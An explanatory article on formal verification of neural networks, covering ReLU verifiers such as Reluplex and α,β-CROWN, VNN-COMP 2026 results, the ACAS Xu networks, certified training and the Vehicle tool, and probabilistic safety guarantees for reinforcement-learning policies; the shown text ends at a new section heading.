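Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit is active and outputs z if z is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly find its largest value. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

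No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Suppose 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a formula contains the condition "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The unit

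ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If the network subtracts all such units from 1, its output reaches 1 only when every condition holds. A second output has to exclude values between 0 and 1, and it can do so by adding up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for all the variables, because this expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions then needs only 600 units. A verifier that could quickly settle every question about networks of this kind could also quickly solve every such formula.

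### Solving constraints

A small example shows how verifiers deal with these cases. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network with two units computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The specification is that y is at most 3.

Reluplex treats the search for a counterexample as a puzzle with linear and non-linear constraints. Let a and b be the outputs of the two units. A counterexample needs a + b > 3. The solver first ignores the exact ReLU rule and keeps only linear constraints that follow from it, such as that a is at least 0 and at most 2. It might propose x₁ = x₂ = 0 and a = b = 2. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but a unit with an input of 0 must output 0, so the solver adjusts the values and tries again. If a unit keeps breaking the rule, the solver splits the problem into a case where the unit is active and one where it is not. Splitting on both units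 gives four cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

No case allows y to exceed 3, so the property holds. In fact y never exceeds 2.

Later solvers use better search strategies. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two such solvers. Marabou 2.0, from the same line of research as Reluplex, adds up how far each unit is from obeying the ReLU rule and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of unit states that it has found to be impossible, so it can skip every later case that contains one.

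### Bounding the output without splitting

Bound propagation calculates limits on the output instead of checking each case. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 3. The interval method allows both units to output 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. In deep networks, the bounds can become looser with each layer.

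CROWN, a family of methods, keeps track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the unit's outputs at the two ends of the range. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so each unit outputs at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two limits gives

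y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the method proves the property without splitting anything. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the limits further.

These methods are sound, because the true output always lies within the limits. But they are incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. The calculation above can't prove the true property that y is at most 2.5.

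### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two approaches and is complete. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each part. It can split by whether a unit is active or by dividing the range of an input.

To prove that y is at most 2.5, the verifier might first split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is zero or negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so the bound holds. If the sum is positive, y is at most x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can be as large as 3, so the verifier splits this half again on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and finds that y is at most 2 either way. It needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, proving the bound for one case without splitting it further can save the verifier from examining billions of others.

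The tool α,β-CROWN accounts for each split when it calculates the limits. It can then process many thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, instead of solving a separate linear program for each.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many units might need splitting than on the total number of units. If a unit's input is positive for every x in X, the unit is always active and needs no split. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its units can be either active or inactive, without changing the network's outputs.

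### Advice for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a large table of scores that the system would otherwise have to store. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

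The Reluplex paper defines ten properties for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Another applies when an intruder is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must then not be the lowest, so the network has to advise a turn.

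Both properties are precise, but neither covers everything a pilot would want. The first doesn't guarantee that the network will report no conflict, because a turn could have a lower score. The second doesn't determine which way the aircraft should turn. Both also concern a single moment, so they don't establish that the two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter, which depends on how both move.

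In 2017 some of these checks took days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so about a quarter of the checks found a network breaking one of its properties, even though these networks are a standard example of successful verification.

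Tools can now also check properties that compare a network's outputs on two different inputs. One such property is monotonicity, which requires that a larger input always produce a larger output. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions in a new set about the monotonicity of the aircraft networks.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition takes place every year and runs all tools on computers of equal cost. In 2026 a tool received 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, but its success varied between networks:

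| Network | Parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4 thousand | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68 to 76 thousand | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier trained on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's units can't switch between active and inactive. The transformers are tiny, but they multiply internal signals together, and these products are harder to bound than the output of a ReLU. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who had proposed the transformer questions, had also removed those that a simple method could settle.

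The sentence classifiers show how far these proofs are from covering a language model. A separate, much larger model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network uses to classify it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains several paraphrases of a sentence and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in it. The winner proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. Even a successful proof covers only the small network, and the larger model could map another paraphrase to a point outside the box.

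In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also applied these methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its attention heads determine which earlier words affect the processing of each word. The team tried to prove that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers that represent the text change slightly, and succeeded for some heads in the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. However, the changes were only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token (a word or piece of a word), so the results don't cover replacing even one token. For the deeper layers, the method estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. These results are weaker than a proof that bounds the error for every input, although the team calls them sound. On a version with 355 million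 parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

Current language models are far larger. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can't look inside the model has to try every text in the worst case, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Even a much faster verifier would need a formula that defines acceptable answers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend concentrating proofs on the parts and interfaces around a large model, where engineers can define correct behaviour.

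### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can use certified training to make a network easier to verify. The training program calculates limits on the network's outputs over a region around each example and penalises the worst result that the limits allow. This pushes the network towards weights that give tight limits, and often leaves fewer units for the verifier to split.

This reduces accuracy. One set of networks in the 2026 competition was trained with a method that combines interval bounds with attacks on the network. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report the share of test images it classified correctly and the share for which a verifier also proved that no permitted change to the pixels could alter the answer. The first three networks in the table classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The table gives the permitted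 change in steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Permitted change | Correct | Correct and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2 steps | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2 steps | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8 steps | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1 step | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Good networks without certified training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained to be certifiably robust to changes of 8 steps, which people would barely notice, misclassifies more than 40% of the images. That error rate would hardly be acceptable for a perceiver in a car, so a designer would have to accept a weaker guarantee or verify a simpler part of the system.

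The wider CIFAR-10 network classified more images correctly, but the verifier proved fewer of its answers robust. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images for the wider network and 6.58% for the other, a difference large enough to account for the missing proofs, so the result doesn't show that the wider network is less robust. Developers who choose the network with the most proven answers may therefore be choosing one that is easier to analyse rather than more robust.

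Developers can also train a network on the specification itself. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) turns a logical formula into a penalty that is larger the more the network violates it. During training, an attack searches near each example for the input with the largest penalty, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce that penalty. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove the original formula. For robustness on handwritten digits, it proved the property for an average of 46% of test cases, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between runs. It proved none for networks trained in the ordinary way. On a simpler rule about confusing clothing with footwear, the average was 97.4%. If a proof attempt fails, developers can retrain the network with the same formula and try again.

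### Rounding errors and bugs

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for either program when an output is close to the specification's limit. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in the competition, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

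The competition's earlier rules allowed counterexamples that fell slightly short of violating the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program. They still gave points for a counterexample whose output fell short by up to 0.0001, but no longer treated it as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so the result in a borderline case may depend on the machine.

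Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, a category that includes missing counterexamples. The winner had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, so a tool can do well in the competition without being written by hand.

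These counts may miss many errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks, but the developers of α,β-CROWN had filtered out nearly all the properties with known counterexamples when they compiled the set, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. Two other sets test for false claims of proof. One uses logical formulas whose answers the organisers know, and the other includes counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find. The winner's only wrong answer came from that second set.

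### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is to require the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check, as Lean's kernel checks AlphaProof's proofs. When a property is false, a counterexample is already such a proof. For a true property, the verifier can record every split it made and, for each final case, a short calculation showing that the case contains no counterexample.

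In the case where both units of the example network are active, a counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" would have to satisfy three conditions: 1 − x₁ ≥ 0, 2x₁ − y = 0 and y − 2.5 > 0. Twice the first expression, plus the second and the third, comes to

2(1 − x₁) + (2x₁ − y) + (y − 2.5) = −0.5.

None of the terms on the left can be negative, so they can't add up to −0.5, and no such counterexample exists. The checker only has to do this addition, using exact fractions, and confirm that the recorded cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers or chose the splits.

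In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to produce proofs of this kind. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, it did so in almost all cases with little extra computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring such proofs from every tool in the competition. Until then, users of most verifiers have to trust a large program optimised for speed. Proofs for larger networks may be very long, because they have to cover every case the verifier examined.

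Even a checked proof applies only to the network that the verifier received. Before installing a network, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster, or convert it for a different chip. If this changed the example network's output weights from 1 to 1.01, the largest value of y would rise from 2 to 2.02. A proof that y is at most 2 would no longer apply, although y would be below 3. Proving a stricter limit than the system needs leaves room for small changes, but engineers must then show that the changes are small. Alternatively, they can verify the converted network directly.

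Researchers sometimes make much larger changes so that a verifier can handle the network. For the competition, they replaced most of YOLO, a program that detects objects in images, with a far smaller network. They also replaced a database index made of several networks with a single network, because the tools couldn't handle the step that selects which network to use. Results for these substitutes are useful for comparing verifiers, but they prove nothing about the original systems. Engineers who verify the exact network they install still have to show that the program around it supplies the inputs the specification assumes.

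## How is that proof joined to the program or planner around the network?

A verifier proves a property of a network's inputs and outputs, which are lists of numbers. People care about what the whole system does, such as whether a car stays on the road. To connect the two, engineers must prove that the surrounding program converts its data to and from those numbers correctly, and that it behaves safely whenever the network meets its specification. If the network acts repeatedly, they must also show that a series of individually acceptable actions doesn't lead to a dangerous state.

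### Three lemmas

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) divide this work into three lemmas, smaller results that together prove a larger one. A program s needs a function h that nobody knows how to write by hand, so developers train a network f to replace it. The program works with quantities that people understand, such as metres, but networks learn best from numbers in a small standard range. A function e therefore converts the program's values into the network's inputs, and a function u converts the outputs back. Wherever the program needs h(x), it computes u(f(e(x))).

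Let Ψ be the property that people want from the whole system, Φ a property of h in the program's own units, and Ξ a property of the raw network. The lemmas are:

1. If a function h satisfies Φ, then the program that uses h satisfies Ψ.
2. If a network satisfies Ξ, then the network with its two conversions satisfies Φ.
3. The trained network f satisfies Ξ.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with an extra step for the conversions. Lemma 1 doesn't mention the network, so engineers can retrain the network without proving that lemma again.

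Lemma 1 suits an interactive theorem prover, such as Lean or Agda, and Lemma 3 suits a network verifier. Neither tool can easily do the other's job. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive prover had a few hundred units, while specialised verifiers have handled networks with up to millions of units.

Neither tool is well suited to proving Lemma 2. Network verifiers can't handle arbitrary code in the conversions or discrete values such as a car's gear. An interactive prover can, but someone would first have to write out Ξ, which might concern tens of thousands of inputs that mean nothing to a human reader. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this lemma the embedding gap. Engineers usually write the specification three times, for the training program, the verifier and the prover, and rely on their own judgement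 that the three versions agree.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, to close this gap. They demonstrate it on a simulated car that drives along a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre line. A network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

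The property Φ is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

A car on the road is at most 3 units from the centre, so its readings stay within 3.25. If the car has just moved from y to x and keeps moving the same way, it will next be at x + (x − y) = 2x − y. The controller therefore has to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25.

The limit of 1.25 is exactly what the car needs. Let p be the car's true position at the previous step and p′ its position now. In the model, its next position is

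2p′ − p + controller(x, y) + (shift in wind speed).

The controller's output is y − 2x plus an error δ smaller than 1.25, so the next position equals

2(p′ − x) − (p − y) + δ + (shift in wind speed).

The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25, δ contributes less than 1.25, and the wind contributes at most 1. These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. The same argument applies at the next step, so by induction the proof covers runs of any length. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.3, the controller would have to keep δ below 1.1.

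The network doesn't receive x and y directly. The conversion e turns a reading x into (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. If a and b are the converted readings, the network has to satisfy

|f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is Ξ, and an expert on cars would struggle to recognise the original requirement in it. With Vehicle, engineers write only the readable version and the conversions, and the tool derives the rest.

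Agda checks Lemma 1, Vehicle's compiler handles Lemma 2, and the network verifier Marabou proves Lemma 3. The compiler gives Marabou two searches for a counterexample, one for each side of the limit. If Marabou finds no counterexample, Vehicle exports the result to Agda, which combines it with the proof about the car. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again.

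A mistake in the conversion shows why Lemma 2 matters. Suppose the specification uses (x + 4)/8 but the car's software computes (x + 5)/10. Every reading would still fall inside the range that Marabou checked, but the network would respond as if the car were only 80% as far from the centre as it is. If the car had been at the edge of the road for two steps, the worst permitted errors could put it 3.45 units from the centre. Vehicle prevents such mismatches between its three tools because they all use one definition. Engineers still have to make sure that the car's software uses the same conversion.

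Some links in the proof also rely on unchecked assumptions. The team proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but has not proved the same for Agda. Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it, and the whole proof assumes exact arithmetic.

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, which they chose because it fits in a paper. A real car moves in more complicated ways and also has to reach its destination and avoid obstacles. Nobody needs a network for this job, because the formula y − 2x meets the condition. Vehicle can't verify anything that Marabou can't, which rules out non-linear conditions. It would give an error message for a rule that compares a distance with v²/2a, the stopping distance at speed v, if v were one of the variables. The toy example does show that the three lemmas can fit together in a complete proof, which the team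 believes is the first to combine both kinds of prover for a program of this type.

### When a network's probabilities feed a logic program

The car's program uses the network's output directly. In many neuro-symbolic systems, a network instead returns probabilities that a logic program combines, as in De Smet and De Raedt's example about happiness, coffee and publications. Engineers may then want to prove that small changes to the network's input can't alter the program's decision.

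Suppose a network estimates the probability r that a traffic light is red and the probability q that somebody is crossing the road. The car brakes if the probability that at least one of these is true exceeds 0.5. If the two are independent, that probability is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − q).

With r = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the expression is 0.72, so the car brakes. Suppose a network verifier proves that r stays between 0.5 and 0.7 and q between 0.2 and 0.4 for every permitted change to the input. The expression increases with both r and q, so its lowest possible value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the car brakes under every permitted change.

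For longer rules, a program can turn the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications and pass each range through it, one operation at a time. This is fast, but the result can be too loose if a probability appears more than once. Suppose a rule relies on one fact if the main road is busy and on another if it isn't. Its probability might be

ab + (1 − a)c,

where a is the probability that the road is busy. If b and c are both 0.9, the answer is 0.9 whatever the value of a. But if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each product lies between 0.36 and 0.54, and adding the two ranges gives a range from 0.72 to 1.08. Interval bounds inside a network have the same fault, and the same remedy can work, if the verifier carries linear limits like CROWN's through both the network and the circuit.

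Engineers could also calculate the expression's range exactly. If the probabilities are independent and can vary separately, the expression is linear in each of them, so its largest and smallest values occur when every probability is at one end of its range. But 20 probabilities have about a million combinations of endpoints. Even the exact range may be wider than necessary, because the network might never produce those extreme probabilities together.

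The logic also determines how tight the network's bounds have to be. If a rule requires ten independent facts to be true and each has a probability of at least 0.95, the verifier can guarantee a probability of only about 0.6 for the rule. To guarantee 0.9, it would need a lower bound of about 0.99 for each fact. A proof of robustness shows only that the decision doesn't change between similar inputs. If the network mistakes a red light for a green one in the original image, the proof may show that it will make the same mistake in every similar image.

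### One decision or a whole run

A planner or control loop uses a policy repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks a single decision, from multi-step verification, which checks whole runs. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, a step-wise property might require that "forward" never gets the highest score for any sensor noise within a set limit. An ordinary network verifier can check this without a model of how the robot moves. The corresponding multi-step property is that no run from any permitted starting point ends in a collision, and checking it requires a model of the robot and its surroundings.

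A policy can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, it might always turn away from an obstacle directly ahead but enter a narrow passage too fast to turn in time. A policy can also fail a step-wise check without being dangerous, if it would make mistakes only in states it never reaches. Engineers knew a condition on single decisions that keeps the car in the crosswind safe indefinitely, but nobody has such a condition for most trained policies.

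Engineers often write requirements on whole runs in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must always stay out of the conference room while it is busy and eventually visit the break room. The robot can violate the first requirement in a single moment, but no finite run can violate the second, because the robot might still visit the break room later.

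### Checking every state

If the environment has few enough states, a program can examine every state the policy can reach. Gross and Spieker (2024) do this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* for policies that choose their actions at random. Their program starts from the initial state, runs the network to get the probability of each action, and uses a written model of the environment to find the possible next states. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. A tool called Storm then calculates the exact probability of events such as a collision.

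The number of states matters far more than the size of the network, because the program only has to run the network once in each state. In one test, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a grid of 25 cells. The model has 25³ = 15,625 states, one for each way to place the agent and the obstacles. The calculation took about 22 minutes and gave a probability of 0.84 for a collision within 100 steps. A third obstacle would increase the number of states to 390,625.

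The largest test used a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, with 40,960 states. When the program considered only the policy's most likely action in each state, the climber never collided with a falling object. When it included every action the policy might choose, the probability of an eventual collision was 1. This is probably because the modeled game has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step eventually leads to a collision. A proof about a policy's most likely actions may therefore not hold for an installed system that sometimes chooses others.

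### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping them according to which of a few statements, called predicates, are true of them. Suppose a network controls a water tank that overflows above 10 metres, and the level starts below 8. At each step, the network adds 2 metres of water if the level is below 6 or, by mistake, above 9, and drains 1 metre otherwise.

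The predicates "the level is at least 8" and "the level is above 10" divide the states into three groups: below 8, from 8 to 10, and above 10. For each pair of groups and each action, the verifier uses a solver to check whether the first group contains a state where the network chooses that action and the action leads to the second group. The solver therefore has to account for the network's weights as well as how the water level changes.

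When the level is in the group below 8 metres, the network adds water only if the level is below 6, so the new level is still below 8. Draining can't take the level above 8 either. Every possible move from this group therefore leads back to it, which proves that the tank never overflows, however long the system runs. A check of single decisions would have found the mistake above 9 metres but could not have shown that it is harmless here.

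An analysis that ignored the policy would fail, because it would allow the network to add water at 7 metres and again at 9. The choice of predicates also matters. With only the predicate "the level is above 10", every safe level falls into one group, including 9.5 metres, where the network adds water, so the verifier would report a possible overflow. More predicates give finer groups, but 20 predicates can produce about a million groups.

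Vinzent and colleagues applied this method to neural action policies in 2022. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues report in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) that the tests used standard planning problems with added unsafe conditions and actions that can have several outcomes. The method did better than predicate abstraction that ignored the policy, and it worked on more problems than listing every state or checking runs only up to a fixed length. But people had to supply the predicates and a formal model of the problem by hand, and most of the techniques that speed it up apply only to ReLU networks.

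### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis suits systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. It starts from the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It repeats this from each new set for a given number of steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run of that length is safe.

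The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose a robot's position x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step a network moves the robot by −x/2, halfway to the centre. After ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of the centre. But a verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of the position (−1 to 1) and the movement (−0.5 to 0.5) computes a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten, because the separate ranges don't record that the robot moves left only when it is on the right. A better verifier keeps a linear relation between the position and the network's output, as the CROWN methods do inside a network, or splits the starting set into smaller pieces.

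Daggitt and colleagues list nine tools for this kind of problem and mention an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, with a category for control systems that contain networks. But Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open problem, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of modelling environments.

Research on aircraft collision avoidance shows another limitation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier studies that used reachability analysis. Two of them proved that aircraft would not collide in certain scenarios, but assumed that both aircraft move exactly as the model predicts. Others allowed a range of accelerations, but still needed strong assumptions. If the range is wide enough, some sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, and the analysis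 marks the system as unsafe however unlikely that sequence is.

### Putting a limit on the probability of failure

Katz and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend, and are simpler relatives of the ACAS Xu networks. Each of the nine networks covers one possible previous piece of advice and takes four numbers as inputs.

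The method divides the possible inputs into small boxes called cells. For each cell c, a network verifier finds the set A of all advice that the network could give anywhere in the cell. The team then builds a Markov decision process, a model in which each state offers a choice of actions and each action leads to other states with known probabilities. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the limit for cell c is

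P(c) = max over a in A of Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′),

where the second maximum covers every cell c′ that the aircraft could reach from c after advice a and outcome i. Cells that contain a near collision have P = 1. The formula assumes the worst advice in each cell and the worst cell for each outcome, so the true probability can't be higher under the same model of the aircraft.

These assumptions can also make the limit useless. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, about 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1. The team then split the cells where the danger changed most from one cell to the next. With 8.9 million cells, the limit dropped to 0.0305.

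For the full problem, the team proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 for every starting state in the model with 40 seconds to go. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The limit sounds high for aviation because it applies to the worst starting state and the model assumes that after a warning the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For one set of starting states, the team also analysed the large table of scores that the networks replace, and found only slightly lower probabilities. Much of the risk for those states therefore probably comes from the assumed behaviour of the aircraft rather than from the networks.

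*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses a similar model for controllers whose hardware sometimes fails, so that an action happens twice with probability 0.2. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) considers policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an action can then differ between states in the same group, so the model stores a range for each probability instead of a single value.

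For example, a network might brake with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 across a group of states and accelerate otherwise. If braking leads to a crash 1% of the time and accelerating 50% of the time, the worst-case crash probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. If the range is too wide, the program splits the group and calculates a new range for each part. A part in which the network brakes with a probability of at least 0.8 has a worst-case crash probability of 0.108.

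The systems in these three studies are small:

| Study | System | Numbers that describe the state | Steps | Best proven limit on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Pendulum with faults | 2 | 7 | 0 for some starting states | 50 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Pole balanced on a cart, with faults | 4 | 7 | Close to 0 for many starting states | 30 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Bouncing ball | 2 | 20 | 0 | 33 minutes |
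| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Cruise control | 4 | 7 | 0.031 | 152 minutes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Pendulum with random choices | 2 | 6 | 0.057 | 69 minutes |
| Katz and colleagues | Aircraft advice | 4, plus the previous advice | 40 | 0.0605 | 10 days |

A high limit doesn't mean that a policy is dangerous. In the bouncing-ball test, the same policy and starting states gave a limit of 0.63 when the program grouped states into rectangles and 0 when it used octagons, which fit the true groups more closely. For cruise control, different settings gave limits from 0.031 to 0.62.

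### How far the proofs reach

The aircraft result covers 40 seconds, and most of the other runs in the table last six or seven steps. Bacci and Parker typically report the longest runs they could check within three hours. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes seven steps in 0.7 seconds. Marzari and colleagues name long runs as one of the main open problems, because many serious failures result from rare events that become likely only over a long time. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a seven-step proof could show that the chance of failure over those steps is at most 0.000007, but the chance of at least one failure in a million steps would be about 63%.

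An induction like the one for the car avoids this problem because it covers runs of any length. Control theory generalizes this idea. Engineers look for a function that assigns a number to every state, and prove that the number is positive in all starting states, negative in all unsafe ones, and can never go from positive to negative while the policy is in control. Marzari and colleagues note that people increasingly train a second network to supply this function. The difficulty then shifts to the second network, which a verifier also has to check.

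The number of values that describe a state is just as restrictive. If engineers divide the range of each value into 100 intervals, four values give 100 million cells and ten values give 10²⁰. Splitting only the dangerous cells helps a lot, but Katz and colleagues still expect the work to grow exponentially in the worst case. They write that their method will not scale well to controllers that take images as input.

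Step-wise checks take much less computation, and some of them can show where a policy goes wrong. On one small aircraft policy, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole region of inputs that lead to an unsafe action. According to Marzari and colleagues, an approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of that region in 12.8 seconds. A planner's designers could use the result to keep the system away from those states or to collect more training data there, but they would still have to deal with the 9.2% that PREMAP missed.

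All the multi-step proofs depend on the model of the environment. In the aircraft study's model, the pilot responds one second late and the other aircraft accelerates in one of three ways. If real pilots take three seconds to respond, the limit of 0.0605 no longer applies, even though everything proved about the networks is still true. Marzari and colleagues add that real systems face disturbances and changing conditions, and that researchers have not settled whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of possible ones. Covering a wider set makes the guarantee more useful but harder to prove, as the studies with a range of accelerations found.

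Most of these methods also assume that the policy has no memory, so that the same observation always produces the same action or the same probabilities. A policy with memory can act differently depending on what it saw earlier, so a verifier has to consider every internal state that some real history could produce. Existing methods tend to include states that could never occur, so they may report failures that are impossible in practice. Transformers, the networks behind language models, raise the same difficulty because their output at each step depends on a history of varying length.

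## What can be proven when the learned part perceives the world?

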